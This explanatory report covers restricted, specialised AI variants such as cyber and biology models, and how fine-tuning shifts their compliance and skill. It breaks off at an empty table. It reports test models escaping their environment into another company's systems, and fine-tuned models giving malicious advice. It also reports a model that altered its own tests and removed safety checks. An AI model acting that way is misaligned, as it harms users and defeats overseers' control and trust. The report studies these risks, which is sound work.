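# Evaluating specialised AI model variants that are not publicly released

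## What is a specialised variant that is not publicly released?

A specialised variant is a version of a general AI model that a developer has trained further for one domain or purpose, such as cybersecurity, biology or intelligence work. The general model is called its base model and is the natural comparison for it. Developers restrict access to some variants, so that only their own staff, vetted customers, governments or outside evaluators can use them. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved security professionals, while its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is open to ChatGPT subscribers. Tests of Sol do not establish what GPT-5.6-Cyber can do or will agree to do, and outsiders without access cannot repeat those tests on GPT-5.6-Cyber.

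### How a developer makes a variant

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers, for example a few thousand pieces of compiled code, each with an expert's explanation of what it does. Training then adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely.

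Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), because a computer can check whether the exploit ran. A technique that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights used alongside them. A developer can keep one base model and load a different small file for each purpose.

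Developers seldom say which of these they used. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers an OpenAI model for biology and drug discovery. Its only description of how the model was made is that OpenAI trained it "incrementally" from GPT-5.5 on life-sciences data and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions.

### Refusals, safeguards and thresholds

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. These model-level refusals are part of the weights and stay with them wherever they are used, while system-level safeguards run outside the weights. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the system-level safeguards around the GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scans every conversation for signs of a biological, chemical or cyber attack. For Sol, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause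 an answer until a separate reasoning model has checked it. Suspicious use can also trigger a review of the user's other conversations, and OpenAI may then ban the account.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, includes an example that separates system-level guardrails from the model's own refusals. The request was for a macOS tool that gets round Apple's Keychain password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Sol declined with the guardrails on, and also declined for approved users for whom OpenAI had removed them, so that second refusal came from the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request. On OpenAI's internal set of advanced requests, removing the guardrails raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber reached 95.0%.

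A penetration tester and a thief could send the Keychain request in the same words. Tasks like this are called dual-use tasks because their results can serve both legitimate work and serious harm.

Further training can change a model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, or its compliance, which is how often it attempts a request instead of refusing. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, it aimed to increase both. A model that refuses a question may get the same score as one that cannot answer it, so testers work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to try to bring out a model's full capability. For example, when OpenAI tested whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could pick out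 the one working protein among five candidates, it gave the model predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Eight months later, OpenAI rated a restricted variant, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

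Most of what outsiders know about such tests comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers topics ranging from disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) to health advice and misbehaviour by coding agents. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card is much narrower. OpenAI left out the general results because, it says, outside biology the variant's capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and its safety training is the same.

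### Five kinds of restricted variant

The best-documented variants are the ones developers sell to vetted customers. OpenAI launched the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, initially for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among them. Customers must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users. This is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users models or settings with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has had two tiers since 10 August 2026. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers purpose-trained models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

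Developers also build variants for governments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Gov in June 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a custom set of models for national security agencies, which only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic claims that the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in languages that matter to national security. It also claims that they went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. The announcement doesn't include results, name a base model or describe the training, so for now these claims rest on Anthropic's word. Using the same safety testing also provides limited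 reassurance, because the company built these models to behave differently from the public ones on material that there is no obvious reason to include in a public test.

A government can also become a customer for a variant made for others. OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to US government partners on 29 May 2026 (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Developers keep some versions for internal use. For example, OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and OpenAI drew on records of that use to estimate how often its coding agents misbehave. That was a general model, though, and hardly a specialised one. Developers have little reason to announce tools that only they use, and good public examples are scarce.

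Other versions exist only for testing. Some of these have refusals reduced or removed, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model knows the answer. A worst-case variant is trained only to measure how dangerous someone could make a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model with reduced cyber refusals when the models escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes the episode but does not specify whether OpenAI had retrained the models or only changed their settings.

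Finally, customers make their own variants. Several developers let a company fine-tune a model on its own examples, and only that company can use the result. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. The base model's system card describes the model before the customer's training.

### Three meanings of "variant"

Two products in the same family can have different weights, or they can share the same weights but differ in their safeguards or in how much computation they use for each answer. How far test results for the public model apply to a specialised variant depends on which of these differs.

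If the weights differ, as they do between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, no earlier result carries over automatically. Training on one subject most obviously casts doubt on earlier results for capability and compliance in that domain, but it can also change behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has to choose what to test again. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI repeated the biology tests and found cyber capability at or below GPT-5.5's level. It did not reassess AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, because the added biology data was unrelated to it. That argument is fair for capability but weaker for conduct, such as whether the retrained model still stays within a user's limits when it works as an agent.

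Daybreak Blue has the same weights as Sol but different safeguards: approved users get Sol without its system-level guardrails. Sol's capability results still apply to them if the testers also worked without the guardrails. Results for the complete public product do not, because a jailbreak test run with the classifiers on, for example, covers a system these users do not have. OpenAI notes that its estimates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 cover the model alone, and it expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards operate. The model-only figure is the relevant one for a customer without those other safeguards.

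It is less clear whether the newest biology model counts as a specialised variant. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.5 to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and described its successor in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) of 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the new model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with no extra training data or further tuning. Only the limits on what it answers and who may use it changed, and it refuses fewer biology questions than Astra does.

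Infobae does not explain how. One possible method is a written instruction. OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to follow a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy is placed before the conversation, and OpenAI can change it without changing the weights. If GPT-Rosalind-6 works similarly, model-level refusals and system-level safeguards are less distinct than the definitions suggest, because a setting outside the weights can loosen a refusal learned in training. The same weights can then also produce different capability scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrects for this by calculating an extra score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide.

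GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing per answer, run in parallel. Applying GPT-5.5's refusal results to Pro is fairly safe, but applying its capability results is not, because a model that fails a hard problem with little computing may solve it with more. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro and evaluates Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing could affect the risk. Extra computing can make a large difference. With roughly ten times as much, the general-purpose Pro outperformed the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in virology, a subject on which OpenAI had not specifically trained the biology model. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 shows how results change with reasoning effort.

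A variant can differ in all these ways at once. GPT-5.6-Cyber has new weights and reduced safeguards, and OpenAI mentions in a footnote that it tends to use more compute than Sol. Any of these three differences could explain a gap between their scores.

A product's name doesn't reliably identify the model version behind it. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced its restricted cyber model with an improved one, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). On 6 August ChatGPT was using a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding tool Codex used the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Cyber* describes that name as an "alias" for the company's most advanced purpose-trained cyber models, so OpenAI can put different weights behind it. Test results are therefore hard to use unless they state the date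 and the model version.

### Why developers build models they do not release

Developers usually make these variants because general models refuse too much legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. In an example from OpenAI, a defender wants a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web library, to confirm that a fix works. GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards blocks or declines the request. For a user in the trusted access programme, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target, which is part of a penetration tester's job.

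An intruder could use the same steps, which is the case against releasing such a model to everyone. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues for wide access to its models because it expects this to favour defenders. In its tests, the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This argument is weaker for a variant that OpenAI has trained to write exploits and to refuse less.

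Developers instead rely mainly on vetting customers rather than restricting the model's answers. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI calls trusted access the primary safeguard and runs no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers as they appear, though it still trains the model to refuse requests that would meaningfully enable biological weapons. Daybreak relies on identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, for individual accounts since September 2026, hardware security keys. This approach depends on how good the vetting is, because someone with a stolen account or a dishonest employee at an approved company can also use the permissive model. Even careful vetting doesn't stop a model from misbehaving by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment".

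### Restricted releases in 2026

Access to restricted models tends to widen over time. GPT-Rosalind expanded from US customers to eligible organisations worldwide in five months, and GPT-5.6-Cyber opened to every Daybreak Red customer within three months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) covers the first steps in the sequence below, including Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos was a new model, not a variant, but access to it was restricted in the same way.

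| Date | Release | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme | Verified security professionals | SiliconANGLE |
| Early April | Anthropic's Mythos | About 40 organisations | SiliconANGLE |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber | SiliconANGLE |
| 16 April | GPT-Rosalind, research preview | Qualified US enterprise customers | OpenAI |
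| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, limited preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 29 May | Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and US government partners | OpenAI |
| 3 June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Approved research organisations and government partners | OpenAI |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users in Daybreak Red | OpenAI |
| 11 September | GPT-Rosalind leaves research preview | Eligible organisations worldwide | OpenAI |
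| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved organisations | Infobae |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | CNA |
| 5 November | GPT-5.6-Cyber, wider access | All Daybreak Red customers | CNA |

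## How does specialised training change what a model can do and what it agrees to do?

Specialised training can make a model better at a task, more willing to attempt it, or both. Four things have to happen before someone gets useful help with a dual-use task. The user gets access to the model, the system-level safeguards do not block the request, the model complies, and the model succeeds. The chance of useful help is the product of the four probabilities:

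P(useful help) = P(access) × P(not blocked) × P(complies) × P(succeeds)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. P(succeeds), for example, is the share of attempted tasks that the model gets right.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A base model complies with 5% of requests for a working exploit and succeeds in 40% of its attempts. Its developer trains a variant that complies with 90% of the requests and succeeds in 45% of its attempts. The user has access to both models and no classifier intervenes, so the first two probabilities are 1.

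| Model | Complies | Succeeds | Useful help, one request | Useful help, up to 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 2% | 25.7% |
| Only capability changes | 5% | 45% | 2.25% | 28.9% |
| Only compliance changes | 90% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Variant (both change) | 90% | 45% | 40.5% | 45% |

With one request, useful help rises from 2% to 40.5%, but the capability gain alone would have raised it only to 2.25%. A tester who compared only capability would find a gain of five percentage points and miss nearly all of the twentyfold increase in useful help. The invented jump in compliance is not extreme, since OpenAI reported a wider gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced cyber requests.

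Vetting customers lowers the first probability. To bring the variant back to the base model's 2%, vetting would have to keep out about 95% of the people who would misuse it. The formula doesn't account for intent, though, and an honest defender benefits from the same twentyfold increase.

The product of the four factors is easy to misuse because they are not independent. Testers usually measure them separately, often on different requests. Suppose a model refuses the most dangerous requests and these are also the hardest. Its success rate on the tasks it attempts will then overstate how well it would do on the refused ones once training removes the refusals. A single change can also affect more than one factor. An approved customer gets access and fewer blocks at the same time, and one set of training examples can teach both a skill and a readiness to use it.

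A user can also ask again. The last column of the table assumes that each request has an independent chance of being answered, 5% for the base model and 90% for the variant, and that the model either can or cannot do the task. Over 20 requests, the base model answers at least once 64% of the time. Its rate of useful help rises to 25.7%, against 45% for the variant, so the gap shrinks from twentyfold to less than twofold. Capability is then the main limit on a persistent user. The assumption of independence favours the user, because a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again. Repeated attempts also give a monitoring system more chances to detect the account.

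### Refusals reduced on purpose

A developer can remove a model's refusals by changing its training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that the company uses for internal evaluations. OpenAI first filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the data for the later stages of training. It then trained the model to answer every query, using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers.

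The training also changed the model's answers to harmless questions, although in the formula it should only raise compliance. Wang and colleagues gave the model 44 prompts that might draw out malicious intent or illegal or unethical recommendations, and 7% of its answers contained one of these. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues think the model had generalised from being trained to give such answers on request.

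The removal of refusals can also be incomplete. A helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, still refused in some domains. A test of whether a permissive variant answers the intended requests therefore misses any bad conduct in conversations unrelated to the specialism, as well as any leftover refusals.

### Refusals weakened by harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no one intends it to, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each response for harm from 1 to 5. The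 table gives the share of responses graded 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Both models are long out of date, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Malware was among the categories where safety fell most consistently, which is still relevant to security variants.

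If the training examples always show a model doing as the user asks, nothing penalises the model when it stops refusing, so the weights that produce refusals can change along with the rest. This is probably how specialised training weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

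Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), at Canada's National Research Council, tested the idea of forgetting in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and a same-sized part of Alpaca, after removing the safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which among other things change the order of the examples, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. They tested all 150 saved models on 440 unsafe requests.

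In every combination tested, training a model on human-written data substantially raised the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled. Training a model on its own answers did much less damage, and one pass on its own answers to the Dolly questions improved safety. The loss of safety seems to come from unfamiliar content or format in the answers rather than from training itself. This is a concern for specialised variants, which are meant to learn from unfamiliar material.

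The paper by Fraser and colleagues calls both models instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the plain pre-trained releases. If those were the models used, they would have refused few requests to begin with, and part of the rise could come from learning to answer questions at all. The study by Qi and colleagues does not have this problem, since both of its models had already had safety training.

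The scores also varied by chance. After four training passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another. In one example, the same trained model scolded the user for a racist request and then, on a second try, wrote the abuse. A nine-point gap between two variants may therefore come from the seed alone, so one test of one saved model is weak evidence that either is safer. Fulfilling a request can also mean very different things, and Fraser and colleagues ask whether incomplete code for a cyberattack should count as real harm.

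General instruction sets like Dolly differ from the narrow data a developer would use to specialise a model. *DataRx* (2026) reports results that contradict an earlier study's conclusion that people with harmless aims were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when training for a specific task. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found weaker refusals in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school maths, sentence sentiment classification, and code. Some training examples do more damage than others, and *DataShield* (2026) proposes screening them before training by measuring how far each would shift the model towards compliance. Checking the data for harmful content would miss the damaging examples because they contain none.

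Specialised training may make a model refuse less for reasons other than general forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a handful of harmful examples quickly weakened the internal patterns tied to refusing, and argues that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss. This result may not carry over to training on harmless data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model may still internally represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, a developer may be able to repair the variant with little extra work. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the direction of internal activity associated with refusal in the base model and writing it into the variant's weights.

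### New skill in a domain

Specialised training adds skill by giving the model material and practice that its general training lacked. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network company Cisco trained a security model. Cisco started with Llama-3.1-8B and continued its pre-training on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) of security text. It then used supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples, more than a quarter of them about security and the rest on subjects such as maths, code, chat and safety. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a program checked five of the model's answers to each question.

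On a test that asks for the type of software weakness behind a published flaw, the finished model scored 75.3%. None of the 18 comparison models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, scored higher. On a multiple-choice test about cyber threats, it scored 69.1%, level with a Llama model nearly nine times its size. A small specialised model can therefore match much larger general models on some tasks, which a capability estimate based on size alone would miss. However, both tests measure knowledge and classification, so they do not show whether the same training would help a model write a working exploit.

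In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven open models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi 3 Mini to Llama 2 70B, on 54,928 security examples and measured both their skill and their safety. All seven improved on CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 security questions, by an average of 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 71.25% to 88.50%, but its score for resisting prompt injection (input written to make a model behave maliciously) fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is fully secure. The seven models became less secure in all ten categories of the safety test.

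Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% on the multiple-choice security questions before training and 19.2% afterwards. The first score is far worse than guessing, so some of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in a form that the marking program could read. The training data deliberately included phishing and malware, and ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these malicious examples on safety from that of the harmless ones. They also trained for ten passes, at ten times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues had found that higher rates generally did more damage to safety. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effects of careless training on mixed data than of what a careful developer would end up with.

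### Changes far from the training topic

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

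Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. For each area, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained a separate model on each set and tested it on the same 44 prompts as the helpful-only model. Training on wrong advice in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also the errors a reviewer is most likely to overlook.

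They also varied the share of bad examples. For health advice, 25% was enough to cause misalignment. For insecure code it took 75%.

Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The misalignment appeared in many of the domains they tried, and it was substantially worse in the helpful-only version than in the safety-trained one. Earlier safety training had made no such difference with supervised fine-tuning. This matters for a permissive security variant because its developer may well combine reduced refusals with reinforcement learning.

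A flawed automatic check can reward wrong answers by accident. Cisco's model at first learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the automatic check covered only the final answer, and the team had to add a penalty for such reasoning. In a more serious case, Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests of its own code. By the end of training, the model was cheating about 80% of the time. It passed the standard 44-prompt misalignment test with a score of 0%, but in other tests it more often gave confident answers that it had no tools to find, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of its goal.

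One explanation of why narrow training has broad effects comes from Wang and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training. One feature that became much more active in the misaligned models responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On their account, the model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

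Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and strengthening a single feature raised misalignment in a well-behaved model to as high as 62%. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites evidence that bad advice also suppresses features linked to a helpful assistant, and that restoring them realigns the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) consider the character explanation more descriptive than mechanistic. They compare it with two other explanations: that the model forgets its safety training, and that its internal responses to training questions overlap with its responses to unrelated ones. In their experiments, mostly on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, misalignment usually grew as the model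 fitted its training data more closely. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned risky financial advice equally well with clearly less damage elsewhere.

It is well established that training a model on one subject can make it give misaligned answers on others (emergent misalignment). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) reports on three such models, trained on medical, finance and sports data. On 168 questions from outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

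Researchers disagree about whether good data can cause emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned answers from GPT-4o after training on ordinary human-written data, but the answers came with rambling, half-coherent text. The rate fell below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent, and they doubt that this is the same phenomenon. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. The risk is probably small for a developer that trains on correct, well-checked answers, but the chemistry result is a reason to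 test for misalignment.

Security training is a harder case because exploit code is harmful by design. However, a penetration tester asks for an exploit and gets one, whereas the user in the Python experiment asked for ordinary code and received a hidden flaw, and this difference may matter. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* also cites evidence that "inoculation", telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, reduces the misalignment that follows from learning to cheat.

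The damage is often easy to undo once someone finds it. Wang and colleagues gave 120 examples of secure code to the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, and afterwards only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but they caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. The four-factor formula leaves all of this out because it counts only harm that a user asks for.

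### Training that kept refusals

Specialised training does not have to weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, on the same harmless data that had made the open models less safe. The model then fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when the model answers, but outsiders cannot tell which.

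Cisco's models also suggest that a model specialised for security can refuse harmful requests well. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, Yang and colleagues report a pass rate of 95.00% for the earlier Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and 62.75% for Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their newer reasoning model reached 93.00% with a suitable system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) adds that the earlier model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning, and that it rejected 99% of malicious requests once Cisco added an outside filter. However, Cisco built both the earlier and the newer model from a version of Llama that had never learned to refuse, so these scores cannot show whether a model that already refuses harmful requests would still do so after a developer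 retrains it.

Mixing safety examples into the training data can partly offset the loss of safety from specialised training. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves mathematically that safety data limits the loss of safety, under the assumptions of its model. In the *DataRx* experiments, adding safety data at random gave very inconsistent results, and the choice of examples seemed to matter more than whether to add any.

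In some domains, further training can add refusals that the general model lacks. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) describes case studies in which four general models tended to accept a seriously dangerous healthcare request, and presents further training on healthcare requests as the remedy. Weaker refusals are a common result of specialised training, but developers can work against them.

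### Do small open models predict frontier ones?

Most of the refusal experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can inspect them and retrain them cheaply. Fraser and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. The results can't simply be adjusted for model size. ElZemity and colleagues found that larger models often lost more safety, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse after training than the much larger Llama 2 70B in several categories.

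The training process is probably a bigger difference than model size. An outside researcher typically fine-tunes once and measures the result. A frontier developer can mix in its own safety data, test the variant, repeat the safety training and test again. The GPT-4o-mini result suggests that this extra work helps. The size of the losses in small models is therefore a poor guide to the size of any loss in a product like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained both to answer more biology questions and to keep refusing the most dangerous ones.

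The evidence on emergent misalignment is closer to current practice because Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI with GPT-4o and o3-mini. However, most of their data was deliberately incorrect, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models. Direct evidence about a current restricted variant would come from giving the same requests to the variant and its base model, under the same safeguards and with several runs of each.

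## What do the restricted cybersecurity variants show?

OpenAI has published similar comparisons for its own cyber models. Retraining GPT-5.6 Sol removed nearly all of its refusals of advanced requests. The effect on skill was smaller and less consistent, with the variants scoring higher than their base models on some tests and lower on others. Almost all of the figures come from OpenAI, which ran the tests itself and wrote several of the tests.

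### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber

The series began in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's June and August comparisons start with the GPT-5.5 generation, so they can't be used to compare GPT-5.4-Cyber with its successors.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. Approved defenders then had two levels of access beyond the public model. The first was GPT-5.5 with looser classifiers, which allowed work such as malware analysis and reverse engineering but still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The second was GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI recommended the first level for most security teams and warned that GPT-5.5-Cyber might not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, because its training had mainly targeted refusals.

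In Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, puts more weight on how the model handles long jobs than on its benchmark gains. These jobs involve finding a bug, proposing a patch, running the tests and working out why they failed. Many cyber benchmarks stop at a crash or a working exploit, so they leave out most of a defender's work.

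### A more capable model under the same name

On 22 June OpenAI released what it called the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes this version as more permissive and more capable, and it scored clearly higher than the base model.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |
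| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |

ExploitGym is the closest of the three benchmarks to an attacker's work, and the variant scored about 50% higher on it than the base model did. CyberGym left much less room to improve. Relative to the base model, though, the variant reduced failures by a similar proportion on all three benchmarks, 21% on CyberGym and 18% on each of the other two. The training therefore probably improved security skill fairly broadly, not only the writing of exploits.

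If GPT-5.5 refused some of the tasks, those refusals would count as failures, and part of the gain in the table would reflect GPT-5.5-Cyber's greater willingness to comply rather than greater skill. The table also compares GPT-5.5-Cyber with GPT-5.5, not with the May preview, so it does not isolate what changed between the two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The change still affected anyone relying on earlier evidence. A company that approved the variant in May, believing it was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, had an outdated risk assessment 46 days later, even though the product's name was the same.

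OpenAI also changes its tests, so its June ExploitGym scores are not comparable with later ones. By August it was using a new internal implementation of the benchmark, with tighter isolation and monitoring for misbehaviour. This is the most likely reason the later scores are lower. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% in November, but OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the same benchmark.

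### The Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate

The August reorganisation of Daybreak put most defenders in the Blue tier, which covers code review, incident response, malware analysis and checking patches. The Red tier was for teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits. To measure what Red access adds, OpenAI used the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which is how often a model responds to a set of requests OpenAI wrote about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication, gaining higher privileges and similar tasks.

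| Model | Access | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
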